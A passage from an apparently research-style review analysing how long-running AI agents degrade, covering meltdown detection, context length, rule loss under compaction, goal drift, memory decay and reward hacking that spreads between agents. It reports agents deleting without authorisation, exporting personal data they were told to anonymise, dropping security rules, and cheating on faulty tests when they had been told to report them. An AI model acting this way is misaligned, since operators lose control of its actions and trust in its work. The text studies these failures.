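| All to one tool | 0 bits | No |
| Three to one tool, two to another | 0.97 bits | No |
| Two each to two tools, one to a third | 1.52 bits | No |
| Two to one tool, one each to three others | 1.92 bits | Yes |
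| Five different tools | 2.32 bits | Yes |

An agent can trigger Khanal and colleagues' detector only if it uses at least four different tools in five calls. They describe the spirals as repeated calls to one tool with slightly different arguments, but such calls have an entropy of zero and can't trigger the detector. The most obvious loops also wouldn't last long, because the harness stops a run when the agent makes an identical call three times in six steps.

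Healthy work can also trigger the detector. A programmer who lists a directory, reads a file, edits it and runs the tests has used four tools in four calls. Strong models may have high "meltdown" rates because they do more of this. Comparing flagged and unflagged runs of the same task by the same model could test this. If the flagged runs didn't fail more often, the detector would be measuring variety in tool use. Until that comparison is made, the 19% is not a usable estimate of how often agents collapse.

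### A year of running a vending machine

In *Vending-Bench*, Backlund and Petersson (2025) describe collapses that are much easier to recognise. Their company, Andon Labs, had language models run a simulated vending machine business. The agent starts with $500, pays $2 a day, orders stock by email, sets prices and sends an assistant to fill the machine. Each task is easy, but a run lasts up to 2,000 messages and uses about 25 million tokens.

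Claude 3.5 Sonnet ended its five runs with an average of $2,218, compared with $844 for a person who tried the task once. In its worst run it sold nothing, because it treated an order as delivered before it had arrived and so could not stock the machine. By message 190 of 1,076 it was searching for emergency contacts. It then declared the business closed, and when the daily fee kept coming out of its account, it tried to contact the FBI. Every model in the study had some runs that derailed, and the agents rarely recovered.

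Backlund and Petersson found no clear correlation between these failures and the point at which the context window filled up, and inferred that memory limits do not cause the breakdowns. The finding is evidence against a simple model in which a full window triggers collapse, but it does not justify their broader inference. In most of their experiments the agent could see only the last 30,000 tokens, so the window was probably full for most of a long run, with older messages dropping out as new ones arrived. An agent that forgets an order because it can no longer see the email has a memory problem, even if this happens long after the window first filled. The agent could save notes, but the researchers saw Claude write long daily summaries to its scratchpad that it never read again.

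The worst Claude run fits the contamination model better. One false belief about a delivery led to the failed attempts to stock the machine and to the closure of the business. But a single run is only anecdotal evidence, and five runs per model are too few to estimate a hazard.

The current version lasts a simulated year and makes the business harder to run by adding dishonest suppliers, failed deliveries and customers who want refunds, according to Epoch AI's *Vending-Bench 2*. The score is the final account balance, averaged over five runs. TechRadar's *Claude surprised researchers by running a vending machine business* reported balances of $8,017 for Claude Opus 4.6, $5,478 for Gemini 3 and $3,591 for GPT-5.2. Newer models have since replaced all three. Andon Labs estimates that a good human strategy would make about $63,000.

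A final balance does not show whether a run collapsed or whether the context was full at the time. An agent that traded well until October and then collapsed could end the year with the same balance as one that was mediocre throughout. *AutoVend* (2026), a later benchmark of the same kind, notes that final outcomes alone reveal little about why agents succeed or fail. For survival analysis, the most useful addition would be the date on which each run stopped selling. The first version of the earlier benchmark reported that sales stopped after an average of 102 days for Claude 3.5 Sonnet, about 82% of the way through its runs, and 35 days for Gemini 1.5 Pro, about 44% of the way through.

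### Does length hurt, or what the text contains?

A longer context could worsen a model's performance because of its length, or because it contains more that could mislead the model. Du and colleagues argue that length alone is enough. They took problems that models can solve in a short prompt and put filler between the facts and the question. They separately asked the model to copy out the facts word for word, to check that it could still find them.

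Llama 3.1 8B copied the text perfectly for 970 of 1,000 multiple-choice questions at 30,000 tokens, but its accuracy on the questions was 24.2% lower than in a short prompt. Replacing the filler, essays by Paul Graham, with blank space generally reduced the loss but did not remove it. Performance still fell, by up to 20% for Llama, when the facts came after all the blank space, right before the question. Finally, the researchers masked the filler so that the model could not attend to it, but kept the facts and the question as far apart as before. At 30,000 masked tokens, accuracy was still 7.9 to 50 percentage points lower.

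Larger commercial models mostly lost less. GPT-4o never lost more than 8.5 points, and Gemini 2.0 did better on school mathematics with blank space than without it. Claude's figures are hard to trust because its results on two unrelated tasks are identical to the decimal point, which looks like a copying error.

A year later, *Length Is Cheap, Competition Is Not* (Yinuo Liu, 2026) reached nearly the opposite conclusion. The prompt contained a sentence such as "The secret code of the river is 4821", and the model had to give the code at the end. When the filler was random words, random numbers or one repeated sentence, Qwen2.5-1.5B was right 96% to 100% of the time, even at 32,000 tokens. Accuracy fell to 11% to 21% when the filler was similar sentences about secret codes.

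Almost all of the drop in accuracy came from sentences that gave a different code for the same word. In prompts of up to about 2,000 tokens, the five models were right 97% to 100% of the time with no conflicting sentences and 25% to 52% of the time with at least one. Sentences about other words made hardly any difference. Longer prompts contained more conflicting sentences, with an average of 3 at about 2,000 tokens and 50 at about 32,000, so comparing accuracy with length alone would have made length seem to be the cause.

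The test is somewhat unfair, however, because nothing in the prompt, as Liu describes it, marks the first value as correct. If one sentence gives the river's code as 4821 and another gives it as 7310, a careful human reader would also have to guess. Agents face a similar problem when their context contains an old price and a new one, or three drafts of the same file. But in those cases the latest version is usually the right one, and a model that keeps track of order can find it.

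Yinuo Liu also measured how the models distributed their attention, the weights that determine how much each earlier token affects the next one. The share that goes to the evidence is

a* = e^(s*) / (e^(s*) + Σ e^(sⱼ))

where s* is the score of the evidence and sⱼ are the scores of everything else. Suppose, with invented numbers, that e^(s*) is 1,000 and each neutral token contributes 0.01. Then 30,000 neutral tokens leave the evidence with 77% of the attention. One rival with the same score as the evidence reduces that to 43%, and a second reduces it to 30%.

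In Qwen2.5-1.5B, this decline in attention did almost no harm until the share fell to about 35%, below which the model failed abruptly. This is one of the few measurements that suggest how a gradual change inside a model could cause a sudden failure. Across all five models, the attention share explained 35% to 58% of the variation in loss, while length explained 2% to 8%. Liu did not alter the attention directly, so the link may not be causal.

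The two studies' conclusions about masking differ. Liu found that masking 32,000 tokens of harmless filler reduced accuracy by 46 points, although the same filler did no harm when visible to the model. Masking leaves a long gap in word positions, which models rarely or never encounter in training, so masking doesn't isolate the effect of length. Du and colleagues' results also suggest this. On a programming test, Llama lost 50 points with masked filler but only 19.4 with blank space, which would be odd if masking removed a distraction. Blank space isn't neutral either. In Liu's test of multiple-choice questions with about 4,000 tokens of filler, blank space reduced accuracy from 59.1% to 36.0%, while ordinary neutral text reduced it only to 57.5%.

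Even so, Du and colleagues' finding that visible essays lowered performance still stands, and Liu did not test questions of that kind with visible filler beyond about 4,000 tokens. Both studies found that models can locate a fact in a long text if nothing contradicts it, and the losses in Du and colleagues' study came when the model had to use the fact. Slightly longer lists also lowered accuracy in Zhao's arithmetic. Long contexts may therefore harm a model's ability to reason with information more than its ability to find it. Both studies used mostly small models, and results from the commercial models that Du and colleagues tested suggest that the loss shrinks as models improve.

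### Is there a threshold?

A sharp limit on useful context would make collapse easier to predict, because a harness can count tokens. Wang, Min and Zou (2026) report such a limit for Qwen2.5-7B in *Intelligence Degradation in Long-Context LLMs*. They gave the model 1,000 reading-comprehension questions and scored its answers from 0 to 1 by their overlap with the correct ones. Scores averaged about 0.56 for texts that filled no more than 40% of the 128,000-token window, fell to 0.30 by 50%, and stayed low for longer texts.

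The evidence for a cliff at this point is weak. The researchers used each text at its natural length to avoid the side effects of cutting or padding, so they compared short Wikipedia passages from one dataset with long stories from another. The drop occurs at lengths that only the stories cover, so the change of dataset can't fully explain it, but the longest stories may also have harder questions. Five methods of locating the threshold agreed closely, but four searched only between 30% and 60% of the context window, so they could not have disagreed by much.

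Wang, Min and Zou tested a single model from one open family, and other models behave differently. Much of the loss that Du and colleagues measured in Llama and Mistral occurred within the first 7,000 tokens. Liu found no length threshold. The model failed once rival statements had taken enough of its attention, and a few sentences could do that. Keeping every agent below 40% of its context window would therefore not protect against this failure.

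The clearest threshold in these experiments is the end of the context window. Sinha and colleagues gave Gemma 3 12B ten words per turn and had it write out its reasoning. When the window filled, the share of replies without a readable answer rose sharply to 100%. A harness can predict this failure and compact the context in time, so for agents the concern becomes what the summary leaves out.

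## Experiments comparing the loss of rules with the loss of performance

Several experiments from 2026 test whether a model keeps following its rules as its context grows or as the harness compacts that context. They are the most direct tests so far of whether safety and performance decline at different rates, but only one measures both in the same runs. Most record how often agents broke a rule rather than when they first broke one.

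### Scores that hold while rules disappear

Salle and colleagues ran coding agents on three long benchmarks: reproducing research papers, rebuilding a command-line program from a working copy and its documentation, and training a small language model. They set the harness to compact the context at different points, from 160,000 to 380,000 tokens. GPT-5.4 went through about 15 compactions per run at the lowest setting and 2 at the highest, yet its scores were similar across settings. Claude Opus 4.6's scores were also similar across settings. Both models have context windows of about a million tokens. GPT-5.3-Codex, an older model with a 400,000-token window, did worse at reproducing research papers when compaction came early, scoring 0.38 instead of about 0.60.

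These averages leave out runs that produced no valid submission, and the researchers kept launching runs until enough had succeeded. No agent failed this way on the research papers. These failures were common on the other two benchmarks, but the paper reports their rates only for the lowest threshold. Scores on those benchmarks could therefore stay flat even if more runs collapsed as compactions accumulated.

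The program-rebuilding task had three rules: the agent must not copy the original program, use the internet, or submit anything derived from the original. On average, the first summary omitted 0.92 of these rules, the tenth 1.93 and the thirtieth 2.65, even though the summarising prompt included an instruction to keep constraints. The number of rules omitted per summary varied widely between models, from 0.51 for Opus to 1.76 for GPT-5.4 and 2.73 for GPT-5.3-Codex.

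Salle and colleagues describe this loss as compounding because the model writes each summary from the previous one, but the rules disappear more slowly than they would under a constant hazard. If every surviving rule had the same 31% chance of disappearing at each compaction, an average of 2.9 of the three rules would be gone by the tenth. Frailty probably explains the difference, since a rule lasts much longer in Opus's summaries than in those of GPT-5.3-Codex. The later averages also come mainly from the two GPT models, because Opus compacted only about five times per run even at the lowest threshold. The loss for any single model may therefore grow less than the averages suggest.

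An agent can re-read its saved files but not a rule that existed only in the context. A summary is also meant to let the agent continue its task, which it can do without knowing that it isn't allowed to use the internet.

Real coding sessions fit this explanation. The researchers extracted 269 instructions that people had given an agent before a compaction, across 44 sessions. The next summary lost 6% of the instructions about what to build, 36% of those about how to work, and 37% of those about what to leave alone. Unlike a finished feature, an instruction to pause for review between stages usually leaves no trace in the code.

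The overall loss in these sessions was 19%, far below the 83% Wang and colleagues found in the study that included the inbox experiment. They mostly used smaller open models as summarisers, and they inserted many of their rules into unrelated conversations. These differences can't fully explain the gap, because no summariser they tested kept more than 28.6% of a set of constraints from real software issues. The choice of summariser and its instructions probably matter a great deal.

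Wang and colleagues also found that most summarisers were better at keeping rules stated near the end of the history than rules stated at the start, where people tend to put them. Retention was also higher with shorter histories. In one set of tool-using conversations, it reached about 90% with 10,000 tokens of history, while the best open summariser kept only about 36% of rules with 100,000. Compacting earlier would therefore preserve more rules at each compaction but also require more compactions, and nobody has measured which effect is larger over a whole run.

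### Whether agents break the rules they have lost

A missing rule does no harm if the agent behaves well anyway. Salle and colleagues checked this in both settings:

| | Summary omitted the rule | Summary kept the rule |
|---|---|---|
| Rebuilding programs: agent broke the rule before the next compaction | 23 of 3,940 cases (0.6%) | 3 of 1,040 cases (0.3%) |
| Real sessions: agent broke the instruction when it came up again | 7 of 24 (29%) | 26 of 137 (19%) |

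In both comparisons, violations were more common after a rule was lost, but either difference could easily be chance (p = 0.33 and p = 0.28). The first comparison was also too small to settle the matter, since detecting a true doubling from 0.3% to 0.6% with reasonable confidence would take nearly 8,000 cases of each kind. It also partly compares one model with another, because GPT-5.3-Codex's summaries omit nearly every rule while Opus's keep most of them.

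In 10 of its 12 violating runs, Opus broke a rule before any compaction, typically within the first 30 steps of a run of about 1,400, so compaction can't have caused those violations. The two GPT models usually broke a rule after a summary had omitted it, but this timing is weak evidence of a link because their summaries omit most rules anyway.

The researchers also re-scored the runs, giving zero to any run that broke a rule. The ordinary score stayed within 0.07 of the task average however many compactions a run had. The rule-aware score fell from 0.03 below the average with no compactions to 0.28 below it with 32 or more. This looks like the predicted asymmetry, but longer runs also have more opportunities to break a rule. The 26 violations in the table's first row occurred over 1,660 compactions, a rate of about 1.6% per compaction. At that rate, about 40% of runs would have broken a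 rule by the thirty-second compaction even if the hazard stayed constant.

### When the agent is certain to meet a forbidden request

Chen built a test in which the rule always matters. Each conversation states a rule, continues with unrelated work and ends with a request that would break the rule. With the full history in view, none of the seven models broke the rule. After a single compaction, they broke it in 30% of conversations. The violation rate was 0% when the summary kept the rule and 38% when it did not. The last two figures include some conversations with planted text meant to push the rule out of the summary, but violation rates in those conversations were slightly lower than under ordinary compaction.

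Without any rule, the models carried out the forbidden request 47% of the time, so losing a rule seems to return an agent to roughly its default behaviour rather than make it reckless. Chen stresses that DeepSeek-V4 carried out the request more often after compaction (59%) than without a rule (37%), but each figure comes from 27 conversations, and most of the other models showed the opposite.

The default also explains why compaction affected some rules much more than others. Compaction raised violations by 50 percentage points for five rules an organisation might set, such as writing emails only in English or buying nothing above $100. It raised them by only 6 points for four safety norms that training also supports. The overall figure of 30% averages these nine tasks, so it would have been lower in a test with a larger share of safety norms.

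Chen's violation rate after a rule was lost is about 60 times higher than the 0.6% that Salle and colleagues observed. The two can be reconciled by splitting the hazard in two:

hazard of breaking a rule = chance that the rule becomes relevant × chance that the agent breaks it when it does

Chen's design sets the first factor to one, but in real work it can be small. In the coding sessions, half of the lost instructions that Salle and colleagues could follow up never became relevant again. An operator would need to estimate both factors, and the first depends more on the job than on the model.

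To find out whether the summariser or the acting agent was responsible, Chen had one model write the summary and another act on it. These are the violation rates on the five organisational rules, with 15 conversations behind each figure:

| Model that wrote the summary | DeepSeek acts | GLM acts | Claude acts |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek | 93% | 53% | 33% |
| GLM | 13% | 7% | 7% |
| Claude | 60% | 53% | 47% |

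GLM looked safe when it used its own summaries, but broke rules in about half of conversations when it used summaries from DeepSeek or Claude. Both the summariser and the agent affected the violation rate, although Chen concludes that violations follow the summariser and not the agent. The summariser mattered more, with average rates ranging from 9% to 60% across summarisers and from 29% to 55% across agents. With DeepSeek's summaries, however, the rate varied by 60 percentage points depending on the agent. GLM's summaries were not always reliable either. With the summarising component of LangMem, a widely available software library, GLM broke the rule in 14 of 20 conversations (70%).

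Another experiment suggests that the missing rule causes the violations, rather than the length of the conversation. GLM never broke a rule in an uncompacted conversation of 5,900 tokens. When given a summary with the rule removed, it broke the rule 60% of the time, and restoring the rule to the same summary brought the rate back to zero. This is good causal evidence, although 5,900 tokens is too short to show much about how length affects real runs.

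Repeating the compaction four times raised violations to 78%. A constant hazard could explain this increase too, because a 32% chance of losing the rule and then breaking it at each round would add up to 78% after four. The summaries in Chen's main experiments were also deliberately short. When Chen raised the word limit from 15 to 300, the rule's survival rate rose from 23% to 88%.

### Putting the rule back

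If agents misbehave because a rule is missing, restoring it should fix the problem. Chen had the harness store the rule separately and insert it word for word after every compaction. Violations returned to 0% for all seven models, and the insertion added only about 47 tokens. The agents did not become overcautious. They completed 99% of permitted requests in a test with the rule re-inserted, compared with 90% when it was just somewhere in the history. Putting the rule in the system prompt, which the harness did not compact, worked just as well.

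A harness can't re-insert rules unless it can identify them. Wang and colleagues used a small model to copy any standing rule from each user message into a separate list, which the harness adds to every summary. The list captured over 90% of the rules, and compliance rose from about 54% to between 93% and 96%. However, they measured compliance by having a model choose between two courses of action, so 54% is barely better than guessing. A model that picks the right answer in this test might also still do the wrong thing in the middle of a job.

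Results from agents at work are less encouraging. In the inbox experiment, agents still made unauthorised deletions in 13 of 100 sessions when the rule was restated after compaction. In the real coding sessions, agents broke 19% of the instructions that the summary had kept and that later applied. Chen's agents had to make only one decision, soon after reading the rule, while an agent that works for hours has many more chances to break it.

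So re-inserting rules adds little overhead and is clearly worth doing, but it doesn't guarantee compliance. It also wouldn't have prevented the violations by Opus, which happened while the original instructions were still in the context.

### Do prohibitions fade faster than requirements?

Gamage (2026), in *Omission Constraints Decay While Commission Constraints Persist in Long-Context LLM Agents*, argues that agents stop following some rules even when nothing deletes them. In the experiment, an agent helps debug a web application and, on the second turn, reads a policy with eight rules. Three are requirements, such as including an incident number in every reply, and five are prohibitions, such as never using bullet points. At a chosen turn between 5 and 25, the user asks for a long report, and a program checks it against all eight rules.

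Gamage's main example is Mistral Large 3. Its compliance with a prohibition fell from 73% at turn 5 to 33% at turn 16, while it always included the incident number. The paper presents this as a general difference between prohibitions and requirements, and warns that the rules protecting real systems are mostly prohibitions. But that prohibition is a single rule, the one against bullet points. The results for all eight rules, from conversations without extra tools, give a different picture:

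| Compliance at turn 5 → turn 25 | Mistral Large 3 | Nemotron 120B | Qwen 3.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| *Requirements* | | | |
| End with a set audit phrase | 100% → 100% | 43% → 87% | 47% → 33% |
| Begin with "STATUS:" | 100% → 100% | 57% → 100% | 100% → 100% |
| Include the incident number | 100% → 100% | 37% → 100% | 100% → 100% |
| *Prohibitions* | | | |
| No bullet points | 73% → 20% | 77% → 63% | 60% → 10% |
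| No code blocks | 100% → 53% | 100% → 100% | 100% → 93% |
| No headers | 100% → 87% | 100% → 100% | 100% → 100% |
| No first person | 100% → 97% | 100% → 97% | 100% → 93% |
| No use of "however" | 100% → 100% | 100% → 97% | 100% → 100% |

Most of the decay comes from the rule against bullet points. Mistral also used more code blocks as conversations grew, but all three models largely followed the other prohibitions. From the start, Qwen left the audit phrase off the end of most of its reports. Averaged over every rule and all six depths, Qwen broke its requirements more often than its prohibitions (21% against 15%), and so did Nemotron (16% against 9%). A fourth model, Gemma 4 31B, followed every rule throughout these conversations. The general claim therefore holds only for Mistral.

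A narrower explanation fits better, which is that models strongly tend to use bullet points in long reports, and an instruction read many turns ago may not be enough to stop them. Requirements that leave a visible mark also have an advantage, because the model sees its own earlier replies beginning with "STATUS:" and continues the pattern. Gamage acknowledges that the experiment can't separate this from the model paying less attention to the policy over time. Continuing the pattern would be the same mechanism as the self-conditioning that Sinha and colleagues found with planted errors, except that here it helps the model follow the rule. A model that breaks the rule with one bullet point may likewise go on to imitate it.

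The amount of text seems to matter more than the number of turns. Adding 20 descriptions of cloud-computing tools, about 10,000 tokens in all, cut Qwen's compliance with the bullet-point rule at turn 5 from 60% to 10%. In a regression across the models, token count predicted failures but turn number did not. This resembles Zhao's finding that a longer task can be harder from its first step.

Findings about formatting rules also may not apply to safety rules. Gamage chose formatting rules because a program can check them reliably and safety training doesn't reinforce them, and left rules such as "never reveal API keys" for later work. Chen's results suggest that models would keep safety rules better, at least where training supports them. But in the coding sessions, summaries lost instructions about how to work about as often as instructions about what not to touch, which casts doubt on the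 distinction between the two kinds of rule.

Gamage recommends repeating the rules before compliance drops below 50%, or about every seven turns for Qwen and every ten for Mistral. The paper reports no test of this. The 50% threshold is also too late for any important rule, because an agent at that point would be breaking it in about half of its reports.

*SEQUOR* (2026) supports the broader point that models follow instructions less well as conversations get longer. It tested models in 1,400 simulated conversations of 50 turns each. Even when a model had only one constraint to follow, accuracy fell by more than 11% between the first turn and the last.

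### Drift towards a model's own values

Agents also abandon instructions they can still see. In *Asymmetric Goal Drift in Coding Agents Under Value Conflict*, Saebo, Gibson and colleagues (2026) gave coding agents a rule in the system prompt that favoured one value over another. For example, one rule required the agent to write passwords directly into the code for convenience, and its counterpart prohibited this for security. Each run consisted of 12 programming requests in random order, so later requests were no harder than earlier ones. In half of the conditions, the code contained comments arguing against the rule.

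Without those comments, the agents drifted little, except that GPT-5 mini and Grok Code Fast 1 broke the convenience rule more often as the run went on. The program counted a violation whenever the listed passwords were missing from the code. A second check, in which a model looked for deliberate violations, found none, so the agents may have forgotten the rule or made mistakes.

With the comments, GPT-5 mini and Claude Haiku 4.5 often abandoned rules that went against privacy or security, but rarely abandoned rules that protected them. When told to favour speed over security checks, GPT-5 mini was breaking that rule in every run by the ninth request. Grok, in contrast, abandoned a privacy rule and began exporting personal data that it had been told to anonymise. The comments were planted, so these rates are weak evidence about ordinary use, although colleagues do leave similar comments in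 real code.

An agent can break a rule without causing harm. For example, an agent that refuses to put a password in the code disobeys its operator but arguably makes the system safer. If an analyst counts every broken rule as a loss of safety, a run that drifts towards caution will look the same as one that drifts towards danger. The numerator of the ratio R(t), defined earlier, is the hazard of breaking a rule, so R(t) could rise because an agent was becoming more careful than it had been told to be.

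Menon, Saebo and colleagues (2026), in *Inherited Goal Drift*, examined longer runs in which the agent manages an investment fund and must maximise profit, while stakeholders send messages pressing it to favour the environment instead. The drift score is essentially the share of the money in the wrong investments. GPT-4o-mini drifted, but the newer models' scores stayed at or near zero for 30 steps.

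The newer models did less well when they took over a run in which GPT-4o-mini had already drifted. Qwen3-235B and Gemini 2.5 Flash (without reasoning) generally continued in the wrong direction. Claude Sonnet 4.5 with reasoning seemed to recognise the right goal but pursued it poorly, while GPT-5.1 and GPT-5 mini consistently recovered. This supports the contamination model of collapse, since the same agent behaves well or badly depending on the history it receives. The evidence is fairly narrow, because every takeover in this test started from the same transcript.

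Some of the measured drift may not be a change of goal. In a related experiment, the fund was meant to switch from environmental investments to profitable ones. Models put new money into the right stocks but failed to sell the old ones. Menon and colleagues count this as drift because the prompt told the agent to use its whole budget, but it could equally be a failure to clean up an inherited portfolio.

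The effect was also weaker in a simulated emergency room, where most models recovered after taking over. There the system prompt told the agent to put insured patients ahead of uninsured ones. The drift score rose when the agent treated the sickest patients first, which few people would call a decline in safety.

### Cheating that spreads between agents

In *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking*, Vaid (2026) studied agents that could see one another's work, unlike the agents described so far, which worked alone. Each agent had to solve a programming problem in which one of the tests was wrong, so correct code would fail it. Its instructions were to report such a problem and not to write code that merely produced the expected answer. Most of the experiments used one OpenAI model, GPT-5.6 Luna.

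Agents working alone cheated 7% of the time. In teams that shared a record of submissions, 94% of agents cheated after seeing a teammate's cheat marked as accepted, compared with 4% of those that had seen only honest work. Frailty could account for part of this gap, because a problem that makes one agent likely to cheat will probably do the same to its teammates. But Vaid also assigned the records experimentally, and adding one accepted cheat raised cheating from 44% to 96% for GPT-5.6 Luna, from 17% to 58% for GPT-5.6 Terra and from 9% to 86% for GPT-4.1. Claude Opus 5.5 never cheated, and it reported the faulty test in all 84 cases where it saw a teammate's accepted cheat.

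An AI reviewer rejected 171 of 172 cheats, but about a third of the agents that then saw the rejected code cheated anyway. They may have learned a working method from the record and also taken it as permission to cheat.

In 12 networks of 256 agents, Vaid planted one cheater and let every agent see the latest code of six neighbours. The share of agents cheating rose from 11% in the first round after the cheat to 30% three rounds later. Agents with a cheating neighbour cheated 44% of the time, compared with 2% for the others. When honest agents posted warnings, the share in that later round was 12% instead of 30%.

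This breaks the assumption that runs fail independently. It could also mislead an analyst about ageing. Someone who plotted cheating against time would see the risk climb from round to round, as if the agents were wearing out. The more likely cause is that each agent had more cheating neighbours than before. A survival model could allow for this with a time-varying covariate:

hazard for one agent = hazard with no cheating neighbours + an increase that depends on how many neighbours cheated in the last round

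Without that term, the model's estimate of the effect of age would include the influence of other agents. Its uncertainty ranges would also be much too narrow, because hundreds of cheats that descend from one planted example are not independent failures.

Vaid also found that handing over to a new agent with only written notes passed on much less of a bad habit than continuing the conversation did. Agents that had seen a cheat accepted went on to cheat on the next problem 70% of the time if the conversation continued, compared with 39% for new agents given only notes and 32% for agents that had not seen an accepted cheat. In Menon and colleagues' takeovers, by contrast, the new agents inherited the full transcript.

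Re-inserting the rule wouldn't solve this problem. Every agent already had the instruction against cheating in front of it.

### How close these designs come to a hazard

The experiments support part of the claim that safety and performance decline unequally. With recent models, on tasks that save their progress in files, rules disappear from the context while task scores stay level. Chen's altered summaries also give good reason to think that a missing rule causes violations when a situation arises in which the rule applies. The experiments don't establish that an agent becomes more likely to break a rule the longer it runs, or that this risk grows faster than the risk of failing at the task.

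The main obstacle is what the researchers recorded:

| Study | Clock | What it reports | Task performance in the same runs? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Salle and colleagues | Compactions | Rules omitted, and violations between compactions | Yes |
| Chen | Compactions, from none to four | Violations at one final request | No |
| Gamage | Turns | Compliance in one report per conversation | No |
| *SEQUOR* | Turns | Average accuracy | No |
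| Saebo and colleagues | Requests | Violations at each request | No |
| Menon and colleagues | Steps | Size of the drift | No |
| Vaid | Rounds | Share of agents cheating | No |

As with Mittal's accuracy per step, a compliance rate at turn 25 includes agents that have been breaking the rule since turn 3, so it can fall even if the hazard never rises.

Of the measurements in these experiments, the violation counts between compactions come closest to a hazard. Salle and colleagues kept only runs with no violations before the first compaction, and counted the violations in each later interval. They pooled the intervals, so their figures give an average hazard but don't show whether later intervals are riskier than earlier ones. There were only 26 violations, so splitting them by interval would leave very few in each.

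Gamage's program checked all eight rules on every turn from the third onwards, and the full records are public. An analyst could use them to find the first turn on which each agent broke each rule, treat conversations without a violation as censored, and fit the same kind of step-by-step model that Bogdanov and colleagues used for the marshmallow game. However, the hazard would probably jump on the last turn simply because that reply is a long report, which is more likely to contain bullet points, while the intermediate replies answer a generic prompt to continue. Comparing rule-breaking with task failure would also require a record of when each agent first went wrong in its work, which Gamage's scripted conversations don't provide.

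## Experiments and simulations over many sessions

Most of the experiments above cover a single run, but an agent that keeps notes between sessions can carry a mistake into every later job. Zhu and colleagues built the AgingBench benchmark to measure how much such an agent still gets right after many sessions.

The first version, from May 2026, tested 14 models in seven scenarios, with about 400 runs. A later revision tests six models and ten memory systems in six scenarios, with over 400 runs of 50 to 200 sessions. The figures below come from the first version, whose main comparisons lasted only 8 to 12 sessions. Ten sessions are about 40,000 tokens, which a current model could read in a single prompt. In most scenarios the agents forgot things because the harness let them keep only a short summary, so the results describe agents with tightly limited memory.

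### Four ways for a memory to fail

| Mechanism | What goes wrong | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Compression | A summary drops a detail before anyone asks for it | A research assistant reads in session 2 that a cache hit rate is 66.3%, but its summary no longer has the figure in session 5 |
| Interference | The fact is still stored, but the agent picks a similar one | The user asks about a $309 dining budget and gets the $450 travel budget |
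| Revision | A fact changes and the agent keeps using the old one | The user lifts a dietary restriction, but the planner still enforces it |
| Maintenance | A routine operation damages the memory | A clean-up removes a recurring Tuesday appointment |

Running totals are difficult to revise. If the dining budget is $309 and the user spends $87 and then $68, the remainder is $154, which appears in no message. An agent that misses the second expense will report $222, and all its later answers will be $68 too high. This fits the contamination model of collapse, in which one error causes later ones. AgingBench's *Reference & methodology* describes a run in which Llama 3.1 8B kept reporting $893 for nine sessions while the true value fell to $76. The error grew to $817, but the constant answer could have been mistaken for stability.

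### Finding the faulty stage

Zhu and colleagues ask the same questions three times to find out whether a wrong answer arose because the agent failed to write a fact down, failed to find it or failed to use it. The first time, the agent works normally. The second time, the software gives the agent the relevant entries from its own memory, which replaces the agent's retrieval with perfect retrieval. The third time, it puts the correct facts directly into the prompt, which replaces writing as well.

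Suppose, with invented numbers, that the agent answers 40 of 100 questions correctly by itself, 55 with perfect retrieval and 90 with the correct facts in front of it. The differences divide up its 60 errors:

- retrieval: 55 − 40 = 15
- writing: 90 − 55 = 35
- use: 100 − 90 = 10

A better search tool could then fix at most 15 of the 60 errors, while summaries that kept more detail might fix 35.

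Zhu and colleagues acknowledge that the method does not identify a unique cause. A replacement sometimes lowers accuracy, which would imply a negative number of errors. The revised version reports these cases as anomalies. A clean-up that deletes a fact also looks the same as a failure to write it down, so the researchers compare the writing error just before and just after each maintenance event.

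Three models had overall error rates between about 60% and 82%, and their errors had different causes. Writing caused most of the errors in the personal assistant scenario. In the research scenario, which is supposed to test compression, most errors remained even when the prompt contained the correct facts. Those errors can't come from forgetting, and would count as ageing only if they became more common over sessions.

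### Gradual losses

Scores generally fell over the sessions in every scenario. Zhu and colleagues measure the speed of this decline by its half-life, the number of sessions until a score drops to half its starting value. When the harness used a terse summarising prompt, the half-life in the research scenario was between 4.9 and 7.9 sessions for all eight models. A more careful prompt made a large difference to only some models. With it, GPT-4o and gpt-oss-120b never lost half their score, while the half-life for Qwen3-8B went from 6.2 to 5.9 sessions.

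The results table lists an infinite half-life for runs that never reach the halfway point, but treating those runs as censored would be better. In longer runs, GPT-4o's scores with the two prompts moved towards the same low level, so the careful prompt seems to have delayed much of the loss instead of preventing it.

The research score can fall gradually even if the hazard is constant, because it is the share of all key terms introduced so far that the agent can still produce, and that total grows every session. Suppose a summary has room for 20 facts and each session adds five. From session 5 onwards, the summariser must drop five of 25 facts each session. If it chooses at random, every fact has a constant 20% chance of disappearing per session, yet the share remembered falls from 100% at session 4 to 50% at session 8 and 25% at session 16. The revised version tests the agent on a fixed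 set of questions at every checkpoint, which is a better test of ageing.

AgingBench also reports a "hazard proxy", the probability that a session's score is below half the starting value. Like Mittal's accuracy per step, it includes runs that have already failed. If every ten-session run fell below that level in session 6 and stayed there, the proxy would be 50%, although the hazard was zero for five sessions and 100% in the sixth.

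### Losses after an event

Maintenance produced sharper drops. In one scenario, the researchers deleted the agent's history partway through and compared its final recall with that of a matching run without the deletion. The largest loss in the main results was 50 percentage points, for Gemma 4 31B with careful summaries. With terse summaries it lost only 4 points, probably because its final recall was 7% and could not have fallen much further. On the project's website, Zhu and colleagues report a 67% fall after a single deletion, with no recovery.

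These drops resemble the change-point model, where the hazard jumps at an identifiable moment. But many of the smaller drops may be noise. Qwen3-8B's recall rose by 21 points after the deletion, and it is hard to see why losing its history would have helped. The revised version leaves deletions and migrations for future work.

In another scenario, a coding agent had to move its program's stored data into a database in session 8. The share of tests that Claude Opus 4.7's code passed collapsed in sessions 8 and 9. Telling the agent to read its notes more thoroughly raised its average recall from 68% to 91%, but the pass rate still collapsed. The migration may have been harder than the earlier programming jobs. Giving the same migration to a fresh agent with correct notes would show how much of the drop was due to ageing.

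### What a stronger model repairs

In the coding scenario, the agents kept their own notes in files. The scores below run from 0 to 1, except for the error in the last column. The first three agents used the OpenHands harness and the others used Claude Code.

| Model | Facts held in files | Facts recalled | Similar facts kept apart | Changed facts | Error in running totals |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
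| GPT-4o-mini | 0.85 | 0.15 | 0.28 | 0.29 | 11.6 |
| GPT-4o | 0.84 | 0.46 | 0.46 | 0.87 | 5.5 |
| GPT-5-mini | 0.85 | 0.58 | 0.67 | 0.75 | 2.3 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 0.85 | 0.61 | 0.73 | 1.00 | 8.4 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 0.84 | 0.71 | 0.66 | 0.97 | 7.6 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 0.83 | 0.74 | 0.92 | 1.00 | 6.8 |
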